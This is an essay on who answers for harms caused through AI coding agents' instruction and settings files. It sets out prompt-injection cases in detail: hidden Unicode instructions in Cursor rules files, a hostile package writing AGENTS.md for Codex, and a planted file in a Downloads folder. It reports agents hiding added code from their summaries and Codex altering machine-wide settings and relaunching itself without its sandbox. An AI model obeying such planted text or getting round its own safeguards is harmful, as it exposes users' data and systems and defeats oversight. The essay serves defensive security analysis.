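# Who answers for harms caused through AI agents' configuration files

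## What agent configuration files are and who could answer for them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages as well as write replies. Many programmers now give work to agents. They open a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI in their project's folder, type a task, and let the agent carry it out.

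Before the agent starts the task, the program looks for agent configuration files, which determine how the agent behaves and what it may run. Some are instruction files, which contain ordinary prose that the model reads, such as a note to run the tests before finishing. Others are settings files, which the program's own software applies without involving the model, for example by allowing a command or starting a helper program. The difference matters for responsibility because a model may misread or ignore an instruction, while the software applies a setting every time.

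Vendors, users, colleagues and strangers can all write to an AI agent's configuration files. When one leads the agent to delete a database or leak a password, each party can blame another. Since 2025, security researchers, vendors and users have publicly argued over a series of such cases, usually about whether the tool was defective or the user made a bad choice.

### What loads when an agent starts

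The program around the model, which engineers call a harness, loads the configuration files. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven harnesses, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

Claude Code collects the instruction files in the folder where the user launched it and in every folder above it. It adds a subfolder's files only when the agent accesses something in that subfolder. The program joins all of these into one text. According to Anthropic's online documentation in November 2026, text from the user's organisation comes first, then the user's personal file, then the project's. Codex works in much the same way, as OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes, but it stops adding files once the total reaches a size limit. A long file near the top of the project can therefore prevent Codex from including the one closest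 to the work.

Vendors differ in how they describe what happens when two instruction files conflict. AGENTS.md is an open format for these files that several vendors share, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to its website. The website says that the file closest to the edited code takes priority over other files, and that the user's typed request overrides them all. OpenAI also gives the closest file priority, because it comes last in the combined text. Anthropic says that when two instructions conflict, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". This is probably true of all these tools, since an instruction's position in the text can influence a model but no software enforces the priority.

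Settings files do have a real order of precedence, and the software applies it.

| Tool | Instruction files | Settings files, strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Joined, broadest first; the model settles conflicts | Organisation's managed settings; command line; user's private file for the project; project's shared file; user's general file |
| Codex | Joined, user's general file first, nearest folder last | Command line; chosen profile; project's files, nearest folder first; user's general file; system file; built-in defaults |
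| Gemini CLI | Joined, user's general file first, then the project's | Command line; environment variables; system file; project's file; user's general file; system defaults; built-in defaults |

The Codex and Gemini rows are based on OpenAI's *Config basics*, Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* and Google's settings reference for the same tool. In all three tools, the project's shared file overrides users' own general settings. Whoever controls the project can therefore overrule a user, at least until the user adds a higher-priority setting. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also combines some lists across files, so a user who allows four commands and joins a project that allows thirty ends up with both lists.

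Vendors limit part of this power. Codex skips a project's settings unless the user has marked the project as trusted. Claude Code applies a project's prohibitions at once but delays its permissions until the user has accepted the trust prompt, the question a tool asks before it loads a folder's configuration. Vendors can also change these limits. Before version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, any settings file, including one that came with a stranger's project, could switch on a mode that skips permission questions. Anthropic then changed Claude Code's own code so that project files could no longer do this, a change no user could have made.

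### Who can write to the files

A hypothetical firm of eight people runs a ferry-booking site. Ines, one of its programmers, uses Claude Code on the site's code. The firm keeps the code in a shared repository, a project folder with a record of every change.

On her first day, Ines runs the tool's setup command. The agent inspects the code and drafts an instruction file, guided by what *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes as an internal prompt. The vendor wrote that prompt, so it is a kind of template. The command also reads rules that earlier programmers left for the rival tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and copies in any that look relevant. Ines saves the file under her own name, although she wrote none of it.

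When the agent asks whether it may run a command and she picks the option not to be asked again, the program saves a standing permission in her private settings file for the project. She therefore writes to a settings file without ever opening it.

Her colleague Tom prefers Codex and keeps a warning in the project's AGENTS.md that agents must stay away from the live booking database. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no instruction file of its own format in the folder or above it, and Ines has just created one. Unless the agent's draft included Tom's warning, her agent will never receive it. Nobody deleted the warning, so Tom has no reason to suspect a problem. He also adds a shared settings file, and once Ines has trusted the folder, its permissions apply on her machine.

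The firm publishes part of its code, so outsiders can propose changes. One outsider submits a useful fix that changes ten files, including the project's instructions, where it adds a sentence. Tom reads the code closely, skims the prose and approves the change. From then on, the outsider's sentence reaches the model of every colleague whose tool loads that file.

An installed package, meaning ready-made code that the project borrows from elsewhere, can add a configuration file without Tom's approval. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team built a hostile package. While the project was being assembled, the package wrote a new AGENTS.md into the folder. Codex read the file, added code that the user had not requested and left the addition out of its summary. In this scenario, the attacker can already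 run code on the machine and uses the file to take the attack further.

The agent also writes some of its own configuration. Claude Code keeps notes about the user's corrections and preferences, by default on local machines, and loads the start of its index of notes at the beginning of each conversation. Anyone can open and edit these notes, but a mistaken note may stay in use for months if the user never looks.

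The repository's history only partly helps to sort this out afterwards. It shows that Tom approved the stranger's sentence, and it lists Ines as the author of the text that the agent drafted. It has no record of the agent's private notes, or of a file that a package wrote and nobody committed.

### Why hostile text works, and what limits the harm

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text where a model will read it, and the model follows that person's instructions instead of the user's. It works because a model receives its task, its instruction files and everything it looks up as one stream of text. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious instruction files, describes this problem in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic created for connecting agents to outside tools. The paper describes a tool's reply as "data to the protocol but instructions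 to the LLM".

Agents are meant to obey instruction files, whereas something has plainly gone wrong if an agent obeys a web page. A hostile sentence in an instruction file differs from a legitimate one in who wrote it and why, and the model usually has no information about either. NVIDIA therefore describes agents as trusting these files by design.

A sandbox helps because it limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach, whatever its instructions contain, without relying on the model's judgement. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex* describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces, which typically confines the agent to the current project, with network access off by default. However, settings files determine how strict the sandbox is, so a person who can write to them may be able to loosen it. The sandbox also does not stop an agent from writing bad code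 into the project itself, as in NVIDIA's test, where the agent's internet access was off throughout.

### The parties, and what answering means

Suppose the stranger's sentence leads Ines's agent to send the passenger list to an outside address. The model developer trained the model that followed the sentence. The tool vendor built the software around the model, including the defaults and warnings. For Claude Code, Anthropic is both developer and vendor. The ferry firm is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work and decided what it could reach. Ines is the user, who gave the agent its task. A freelancer would be both deployer and user. Tom and the stranger shaped the file. The stranger is the first to blame, but attackers are hard to find and can seldom pay, so in practice the argument is about which of the others should answer for the harm.

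They may be arguing about different things. Answering for the leak can mean fixing the flaw that allowed it, which only the vendor can do if the flaw is in the tool. It can also mean paying for the damage, and passengers would probably ask the ferry firm to do that because it is the only party they have dealt with. The firm may also have to answer to a regulator for its handling of personal data, whoever wrote the sentence. And somebody will bear the moral blame, quite possibly Tom, who approved the change, though no one is likely to sue him.

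Responsibility for fixing a flaw can be entirely separate from liability for the harm it causes. A vendor can repair its software without agreeing to pay for the harm, and may still lose in court if it refuses to make the repair. Much of the public dispute is only about repair, because researchers who report flaws want them fixed. Readers then tend to mistake the outcome for a ruling on fault.

### Control, knowledge and cost

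Three questions help compare cases: who controlled the file or its effect, who knew of the risk, and who could most easily have prevented the harm.

Control has two parts because the people who can change a file often don't decide what it does. Ines can delete a line from the project's settings, but she cannot change which kinds of line take effect before she has agreed to anything. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes how a vendor might use the second kind of control. He has the harness treat the model's reply as a request, not a decision, and he counts project files as a trust boundary because teammates or whoever sent the project may have written them. He writes mainly about a tool he built. By his own scoring, it passed 11 of the 30 items on his checklist and failed 14, which suggests the principle is harder to implement than to state.

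Knowledge is easier to prove than control because of two practices in the security industry. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor before publishing it, which establishes a date after which the vendor cannot claim it didn't know. NVIDIA reported its package attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a hostile package, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment and published anyway. The second practice is issuing a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Issuing one classifies the flaw as a product defect and identifies the affected versions and usually a repaired one. Many vendors can issue these entries for their own products, so a missing entry may mean only that the vendor considers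 the behaviour intended.

Users' knowledge is harder to establish. An on-screen warning proves that the vendor knew of a danger, but it is much weaker evidence that the user understood it.

The question about cost comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. One way to do so is to place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to prevent similar harms.

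In an invented example, a tool has 10,000 users, and each year one user in 1,000 loses $50,000 because of a hostile configuration file. The expected annual loss is $50 per user, or $500,000 in all. A user could avoid it by reading every configuration file before opening a project, which takes two hours a year, worth $120. The vendor could instead make the tool block any program named in a project's files until the user approves it. That would cost $250,000 a year, made up of $150,000 in engineering and $10 of each user's time, and would prevent four-fifths of the losses.

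| | Cost of prevention | Losses that remain | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Every user reads every file | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| The vendor changes the default | $250,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |

The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider here. If the law leaves the loss with users, neither side has a financial reason to prevent it, because a user would have to spend $120 to avoid an expected loss of $50 and the vendor would save nothing by acting. If the vendor is liable, it will spend $150,000 to avoid $400,000 in claims.

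With different facts, the users should bear the loss. Suppose 100 of those users keep the password to a live database where the agent can read it, at an expected loss of $1,000 each. Moving the password takes an hour of work, worth $60, so together they could remove a $100,000 risk for $6,000. If the vendor blocked such access for everyone, it would disrupt the work of 9,900 people who had done nothing careless, and even at $40 each that would cost $396,000.

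The test is hard to apply in real disputes because nobody has a list of what each precaution would cost, and each side will overstate the cost of its own precautions and understate the other side's. The cheapest avoider may also not have known that it was one. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed part of that difficulty in 1972 by asking which party was best placed to weigh the costs and act on the result, which makes knowledge and control relevant again. The test also does not measure fairness. Calabresi treated justice as a separate requirement that could rule out an arrangement even if it kept costs low.

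### How common risky configurations are

Most public projects have no agent configuration files. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, searched 36,710 actively maintained software projects in March 2026 and found such files in 4,738, about 13%. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports 8.45% for a differently drawn sample of 10,008. Nearly all the files are prose. Galster and colleagues counted 9,470 general instruction files, compared with 472 settings files and 138 files that connect the agent to outside tools through MCP.

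*Scanning the Harness*, by Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), gives the best count of risky contents. Most of the team work at the software company Red Hat. They gathered candidates through GitHub labels, mentions in project descriptions, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, and kept 2,660 setups, meaning projects with at least two kinds of agent component. In September 2026, they searched these setups with their own scanner. A separate script rechecked what the scanner flagged, a model assessed the doubtful cases, and one author went through the results by hand.

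They found at least one of three exposures in 409 setups, or 15.4%. The most common, in 260 setups, was an unpinned package, which means the configuration file names a helper program to fetch and start but gives no version. Whoever publishes that program can then change what runs on the user's machine without any change to the file. Almost a quarter of the setups that used MCP had this problem. The other two exposures were broad advance approvals, which let an agent run wide classes of command without asking. These approvals were in settings files in 67 setups and in skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions for one kind of task, in 101. Some setups had more than one exposure.

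Kapner and colleagues counted what the files declare, not what happens when someone uses them, so their figure does not show that 15% of projects are dangerous. A broad approval may be deliberate, and may apply only inside a tight sandbox. The search also favoured projects that advertise their agent tooling, and it excluded 1,633 candidates that held only instruction files, which cannot contain any of these exposures. Adding those back lowers the share to 9.5%. The researchers did not measure how many exposures the scanner missed, and the sample excludes private company projects, where much of the serious work is done.

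The team's scanner wrongly marked a certain kind of permission as allowing arbitrary commands, and the separate script made the same mistake. The team withdrew 62 findings because Claude Code's documentation showed that the tool still prompts the user in the dangerous cases. On the doubtful cases that went to a model, the human reviewer agreed with the model's verdict only 70.7% of the time. Specialists with two programs and the manual misjudged what a line in a settings file permits, so it is hard to expect Ines to get it right from a trust prompt.

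Kapner and colleagues assign remedies to several parties but have not tested any of the remedies. They say that people who maintain a setup should pin versions and narrow their approvals, and that tool vendors should show which version a declaration will fetch and what a permission allows once every other rule has been applied. A maintainer can pin a version by editing one line, but only the vendor can show every user that information before the program starts.

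## Cursor, GitHub and hidden instructions in shared rules files

Instruction files can contain text that people cannot see, even though they are written in ordinary prose and should be easier to check than a line in a settings file. The security company Pillar Security showed this in March 2025. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described an attack on rules files, the instruction files that the code editor Cursor loads. The same method worked on Copilot, the coding assistant from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code.

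The attack depends on Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number. Some Unicode characters are invisible, such as those that join emoji or mark the direction of text. Pillar's researchers used invisible characters to write an instruction in a file that appeared to contain only advice on writing web pages. They then asked Cursor's agent for a simple page. Following the hidden instruction, the agent added a script from an outside site and did not mention it in its reply. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text also described the script as a security measure required by company policy, to get past the model's safeguards.

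Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered on 6 March that users were responsible for the risk. Pillar sent a fuller demonstration the next day, but on 8 March Cursor maintained that this was not a vulnerability on its side. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text.

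Pillar, which sells security for AI agents, published only summaries of these replies, and its post advertises a free scanner for rules files. But while the vendors disputed who was responsible for dealing with the attack, neither seems to have disputed that it worked.

### The case for leaving it to users

In their short replies, Cursor and GitHub seem to assume that the user chooses the rules file, can inspect it before using it, and reviews what the agent produces. If all three are true, the user took a known risk and had two chances to stop the harm. Other vendors take a similar position. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval."

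There are good reasons for this. Strangers publish rules files on forums and in public collections that Cursor does not run, and one such collection has more than 33,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. Cursor cannot vouch for all of these files. It also cannot simply block dangerous-looking sentences, because a sentence that is harmless in one project may do serious damage in another. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through skills, has 30 planted instructions that no agent should follow and 41 that could be legitimate, depending on the setting.

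The duty to review code is also much older than agents. A firm that publishes a web page with an unexplained script would be at fault if a junior programmer had written the page, and it's hard to see why the firm should be excused because an agent wrote it. Even Pillar addresses most of its advice to users, asking them to audit their rules files and check generated code for unexpected outside resources.

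### Who chose the file

A freelancer who downloads a rules file from a forum has plainly chosen it, but Ines, the programmer at the ferry-booking firm, found the project's files already there when she arrived. In her case, Tom made the choice when he approved the outsider's change.

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined how reviewers responded to 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can discuss before accepting them) that altered instruction files in 2,246 popular projects. Of these pull requests, 69% also contained other changes, most often to code. In 949, reviewers commented on the other changes but not on the instruction file. Reviewers raised a real concern about the instruction file in only 792, or 27.6%.

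A reviewer may read a file carefully, find nothing wrong and write nothing, and the study would count that as no review. But Yang and colleagues included only proposals with at least one comment from somebody other than the author, so the share across all proposals is probably even lower.

Cursor also made some of the choice itself when it designed the editor to load a project's rules files automatically. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a later CVE for Cursor 1.7 and earlier versions, in which automatically loaded rules files could combine with permissive settings to let an attacker run commands. The CVE isn't about hidden text, but it treats as a product defect an attack that starts with the kind of file Cursor had left users responsible for.

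### Whether anyone could inspect it

This is the weakest part of the vendors' argument. Karliner found that the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where people approve pull requests, so Tom could have read every word on his screen and still approved the attack.

Some programs did reveal the hidden text. When GitHub (2025) announced its warning, it advised people to open a suspect file in an editor such as Visual Studio Code, which highlights hidden characters by default. Cursor is a modified version of that editor, so some of its users may have had the highlighting too. Users could therefore have inspected the file, but only in the right program, and someone reviewing changes on GitHub's website had little reason to open the file elsewhere.

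Software can find these characters far more easily than people can because it only has to look for certain character codes. Codacy's *Vulnerability in Rules Files With Hidden Unicode Characters* announced a detection rule for the company's customers soon after Pillar's disclosure. Codacy sells code checking, so it had a commercial reason to act quickly, but the speed still suggests that detection was easy. A tool vendor could run such a check before passing a file to the model, and a model developer could run one before the model reads any input. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*, a security researcher's post updated in May 2025, complained that Anthropic had never done so and that Claude followed hidden characters as instructions.

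### Whether people notice text they can see

Stripping out invisible characters would not remove hostile instructions written in visible text. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most directly relevant experiment in *You Told Me to Do It*. They took README files, the introductory documents that come with software projects, and planted instructions in them to leak private files. They recruited 15 people aged 23 to 30 from one European university. Each reviewed three documents, which gave 45 questionnaires.

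None of the 15 participants identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 53.3% of the questionnaires, participants noted nothing abnormal, and in 40% they noted only grammar or awkward phrasing. In the remaining three, they vaguely sensed that something was wrong but didn't find the planted sentence. In one of those three, the participant objected to a line inviting readers to email the project.

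All 15 reviewers in this study missed the attack. The figure is sometimes quoted as 93%, but that is the share of questionnaires with no hint of a security concern. The sample is also small. Even if 18% of such readers would normally notice the attack, about one in twenty samples of 15 would contain nobody who did.

The instructions participants received matter more than the sample size. Kao and colleagues asked them to find sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, and deliberately did not mention security. This is a fair approximation of skimming a new project's documentation, but it doesn't test the careful reviewer Cursor and GitHub have in mind. People who look for security risks do sometimes find them. Yang and colleagues quote a reviewer at the software project Langfuse who noticed that a proposed permission might let Claude read a file of secrets. But only 1.6% of human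 reviewers' comments in their data were about security.

Having another AI model review these files does not yet look like a solution. Yang and colleagues gave three AI reviewers 446 of the pull requests, along with the full projects, and checked how many of 1,912 concerns raised by human reviewers they also found. The best found 3.9% and the worst 1.3%. Of the 38 security concerns, two of the AI reviewers found one each and the third found none. The scoring was strict and gave no credit for real problems that the humans had missed, so it doesn't measure how well a model detects attacks. More worryingly, the reviewing agents loaded the file under review as part of their own instructions, and in several cases obeyed it.

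Kao and colleagues tested detection with 12 rule-based scanners and six language models, and found none that was reliable without too many false alarms. The cost argument therefore differs sharply between the two kinds of text, because a vendor can filter invisible characters at little expense, but neither the vendor nor the user has an inexpensive and reliable way to check a plausible, visible sentence.

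### Whether the user gets to review the output

GitHub's answer suits older assistants, which suggest a few lines of code and wait for the user. An agent that runs commands may do damage before anyone sees a result. GitHub acknowledges this risk in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, warning that an attack can run code "without the user's explicit consent".

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often agents obey a poisoned rules file. Their test system, AIShellJack, placed 314 hostile instructions, one at a time, in five rules files from a public collection. It paired each file with a matching project, asked the agent to tidy up the code and recorded the commands the agent ran. When Cursor chose the model, the attack succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of runs, depending on the project. The researchers also compared editors and models on one project,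 where the lowest success rate was 41.1%, for Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers ran each test once and counted an attack as successful if the agent executed a command that partly matched the hostile one. That definition is generous, but when two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict in 99.1% of cases and judged that about nine in ten successful attacks had run to completion. The wording of the attack mattered a great deal. In a smaller test, removing the heading that marked the instruction as compulsory cut the successes from 15 out of 20 to none.

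Liu and colleagues set both editors to run commands without asking, which they describe as common practice, so no user reviewed the commands. The success rates therefore show what review would have to catch. They aren't evidence against the vendors, who could reasonably reply that these users had switched off the safeguard. There is a separate dispute over what a user consents to by approving a command.

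A follow-up test is harder for the vendors to dismiss. The researchers told the agent to write the hostile command into the project's own code, and it did so in 277 of 314 runs. A developer who later runs the program sets off the attack, even if the editor asks for approval before running each of its own commands. But an ordinary code review could find the hostile line, so the vendors' appeal to review is strongest in this case, provided that somebody reads the code before running it.

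All these tests used mid-2025 versions of the tools, which newer versions have since replaced. The team's 2026 article repeats the old figures without retesting the tools. *Skill-Inject* and the study by Kao and colleagues examine related weaknesses in other kinds of file, so neither is a true replication. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent would obey hidden instructions.

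### What GitHub's warning concedes

GitHub introduced its warning 50 days after it had told Pillar that users were responsible, and it cited Pillar's research in the announcement. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) had already announced an almost identical notice for characters that change the order in which text appears, a problem that already had a CVE. GitHub therefore knew by 2025 that readers could be misled by a file in this way.

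GitHub was very probably the cheapest cost avoider for invisible text. One change to its website reached everyone who viewed a file there, whereas each user would otherwise have had to learn about the problem and install a scanner. Cursor could not have made that change, but it could have checked files inside its own editor.

The warning amounts to an admission that users had been unable to inspect files properly on GitHub's website, although GitHub's original answer had relied heavily on their being able to do so. I would not read it as an admission of liability, and GitHub did not present it as one. The notice still asks the user to open the file elsewhere and decide whether the characters belong there. American courts make a similar distinction. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured party cannot use a later precaution to prove negligence or a defect, but may use it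 to show that the precaution was feasible if the defendant denies this.

GitHub has since gone further with the agent it runs on its own servers. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the service filters out hidden characters, so users don't have to check for them. In November 2025 GitHub also published a rule that all the context guiding its hosted agents should be visible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users alone are responsible for hidden text. The warning on GitHub's website also had gaps. Two weeks after it appeared, the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl wrote in daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) that it did not help with the deceptive characters his project was worried about. GitHub told him it was working on a fix.

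Cursor has changed less, at least in what it tells users. According to its current documentation page, *Agent Security*, the agent needs approval to edit configuration files and, by default, to run terminal commands. Neither rule stops a poisoned file already in the project from reaching the model. The page doesn't mention hidden characters. Adversa AI's *Cursor Agent Security Risks*, an undated assessment by another security vendor, says Cursor loads project files into every prompt without dedicated filtering.

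Cursor also has a feature that asks users whether they trust a newly opened project, but leaves it off by default because the restricted mode disables the AI features. For projects that users don't trust, Cursor recommends a basic text editor, as its earlier *agent security* page did. This keeps the agent away from the file, but a basic editor may not show hidden characters either, so a user could follow the advice, see nothing wrong and then open the project in Cursor.

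## OpenAI Codex and instruction files planted by outsiders

In two reports about OpenAI's Codex, an outsider put an AGENTS.md file where the agent would read it, and neither the user nor OpenAI knew. OpenAI therefore could not argue, as Cursor and GitHub could, that somebody on the user's side had accepted the rules file. The first report is NVIDIA's test of a hostile package, which OpenAI assessed in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's defence was that the attack added no significant risk. The second, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, appeared on 22 October 2026 and concerns a file on a real customer's machine. The company that found the file defended the vendors, saying that their agents had worked as designed.

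### How the package directed Codex

In the test, a user asked Codex to change the greeting in a tiny program. The program relied on a package that NVIDIA's team had written. When the package ran, it checked whether it was inside Codex's working environment and wrote the AGENTS.md file only if it was. On a programmer's own machine it behaved like any other library, so trying it out there beforehand would not have revealed this behavior.

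According to the file, its instructions took priority over anything the user typed. They told Codex to insert a five-minute delay into the program and keep quiet about it. Codex did both and added a code comment asking any AI model that summarised the change not to mention the delay.

OpenAI asked two sensible questions on 24 July: how much worse was the attack than an ordinary compromised package, and wouldn't a reviewer see the extra lines in the list of changes? NVIDIA replied four days later, citing attacks that adapt with the help of AI and the limits of checking changes by hand, but this did not persuade OpenAI.

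### The argument that the file adds no risk

OpenAI reasons by comparing two situations in which the developer has installed a hostile package. In the first, the package writes an instruction file and the agent follows it, adding the harmful code. In the second, the agent ignores such files, but the package is already running as a program, so it can edit the code directly or copy whatever it can reach. If the damage is about the same in both, making Codex ignore these files would not protect anyone.

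For decades, security engineers have closed reports of flaws that can only be exploited by an attacker who already has the access they would provide. Raymond Chen, a programmer at Microsoft, describes such reports with a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* about already being on the other side of the airtight hatchway.

The comparison works only if the agent gives the attacker no advantage over the package alone, which is doubtful in a few respects. One is that an agent can disguise the attack better. A package that edits the code itself must carry a ready-made edit, whereas an agent can fit the harmful lines to whatever program it finds and then write a reassuring summary of its work. The lines still appear in the list of changes, as OpenAI pointed out, so the disguise doesn't change what the attacker can do, but it affects the odds of detection because a reviewer who trusts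 the summary is less likely to look.

An agent may also have access that an installed package lacks. In NVIDIA's test, the agent's internet access was off, but its proposed change would leave the isolated environment and reach the team's shared code. NVIDIA suggests that an attacker could use this route to run code in the automated checks that many teams apply to each proposed change. A user may also have given the agent logins that an installed package could not easily use.

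The planted file can also outlast the package. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, a 2026 post on a personal blog, notes that Codex keeps the file's text even when it condenses a long conversation. CoderLegion's *I handed Claude Code the keys* describes a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which planted a start-up command in an agent's settings file. Developers who removed the poisoned package and cleared their stored copies still had the command on disk, ready to run in the next session. Ordinary malware can persist too, but people have had years to learn where to look for it, while agent configuration files are a new hiding place.

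On balance, OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable for the case NVIDIA brought, and NVIDIA agreed. But it depends entirely on the attacker already being able to run code, and some attackers plant files without that ability. Google Cloud describes a real settings file, inside a supposed coding exercise, that caused an attacker's code to download and run when someone opened the folder. Google linked the file to a group of attackers it tracks, and the file went undetected for several days after it first reached a public scanning service.

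### A file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, had its product stop a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a package known to be malicious. Two of its researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, found that the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file was about 13 kilobytes of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines, with the harmful part near the end. Nobody at the customer had put it there, and nobody could explain how it had arrived.

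Forever Security thinks the web is the likely danger, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can choose the file's name. The firm built such a page to prove it. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, although they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. This proves that the route exists, but not that anyone used it against this customer.

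The gap matters for responsibility. If a web page delivered the file, the attacker had no foothold on the machine, and OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA does not apply. If a malicious program already running there wrote the file, the case is much closer to NVIDIA's, and OpenAI could give the same answer.

Even after the file arrives, someone has to start an agent in that folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent there, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. The site VPNLab reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* that Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there.

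These figures sound worse than they are. Forever's customers are mostly companies, and one employee who opens an agent in Downloads once is presumably enough to put a whole company in the "half". The 1,300 sessions mean little without the total number of sessions. Forever's executive summary also describes what appears to be the same half differently, as companies whose employees run these assistants at all. The habit is evidently common enough to matter, but these figures don't show how many users it exposes.

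### What the test rates measure

Forever then ran the customer's file, unaltered, in an isolated copy of a computer. Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that most of these runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package only once. Before installing anything, Codex changed its own settings for the whole computer so that every later session, in any project, would start the attacker's program.

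For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, modelled on the attacker's file. It presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. The change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, adds that the researchers' own code ran within the same session in only about a fifth of the attempts.

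The tests show that both agents often follow a hostile file, but the figures of 90 and 50 are weak evidence of how large the difference between them is. The researchers said that Claude was much harder to fool. However, the two tests used different files with different aims. One was written by a criminal who had presumably tuned it for Codex, and the other by researchers adapting the idea to a second product. Nobody outside the firm has repeated either test.

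### Whether there was anything to patch

Forever holds that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix. An agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is doing what its makers intended, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page, a fake site built to steal passwords. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* tells users to put their review rules in AGENTS.md, so a Codex that ignored the file would be broken.

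The browser comparison, however, works against the vendors. In 2006 Firefox and Internet Explorer both began warning users about known phishing sites, although neither browser displayed pages incorrectly. Their makers changed the design because people were getting hurt. A vendor who says a product is "working as designed" rebuts the claim that it malfunctioned, but doesn't show that the design was good.

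An agent tool could treat files from the web as untrusted, as other software already does. Windows and macOS label files that a browser saves, and since 2022 Microsoft Office on Windows has used that label to block macros (small programs inside documents) by default. An agent tool could check for the same label before loading an instruction file. People who download whole projects would have to answer one more question. Some programs that unpack archives drop the label, so a few hostile files would get through. The check also would not stop NVIDIA's package, which wrote its file locally.

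A tool could also treat some folders differently. Markovic reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, but that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Codex would then also follow an AGENTS.md that a web page drops there months later. OpenAI could exclude Downloads from lasting trust, since probably few people keep a real project's instructions there.

Or the vendor could ask users to trust the contents of an instruction file instead of the folder, and ask again whenever such a file appears or changes. The programmers' utility direnv, which loads settings when someone enters a folder, already works this way. This approach would have caught the planted file in both reports, provided the user read the question. In a project whose instructions change every week, many users would soon stop reading it.

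Claude Code also reads the folders above the one where the user started it, so, as KIberblick points out, a file in Downloads affects sessions in its subfolders too. Suppose Ines, the ferry firm's programmer, unpacks a supplier's project inside her Downloads folder and inspects every file in it. A planted AGENTS.md one level up can still reach her agent if there is no CLAUDE.md to displace it, and she would have no reason to look there.

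Forever's claim is weakest for what Codex did after reading the file. Codex rewrote machine-wide settings and, when its sandbox blocked the network, started a second copy of itself with protections switched off. A vendor could patch this, in the ordinary sense of the word, by requiring a person's approval for both steps and enforcing that requirement outside the model's control. Every legitimate instruction file would still work.

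KIberblick tells its readers that it is up to them to avoid the danger, and that they can do so simply by starting agents only in a project folder they know. A well-informed person can easily follow that advice. But by Forever's own account, people start agents in Downloads all the time. Each of them would have to learn why that is dangerous, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic could change a default once. For this folder, the tool vendor is very probably the cheapest cost avoider. Forever's post tells security managers that the risk is "yours to manage", but Forever has a commercial reason to take that view, since customers must pay somebody to monitor a danger that vendors cannot remove.

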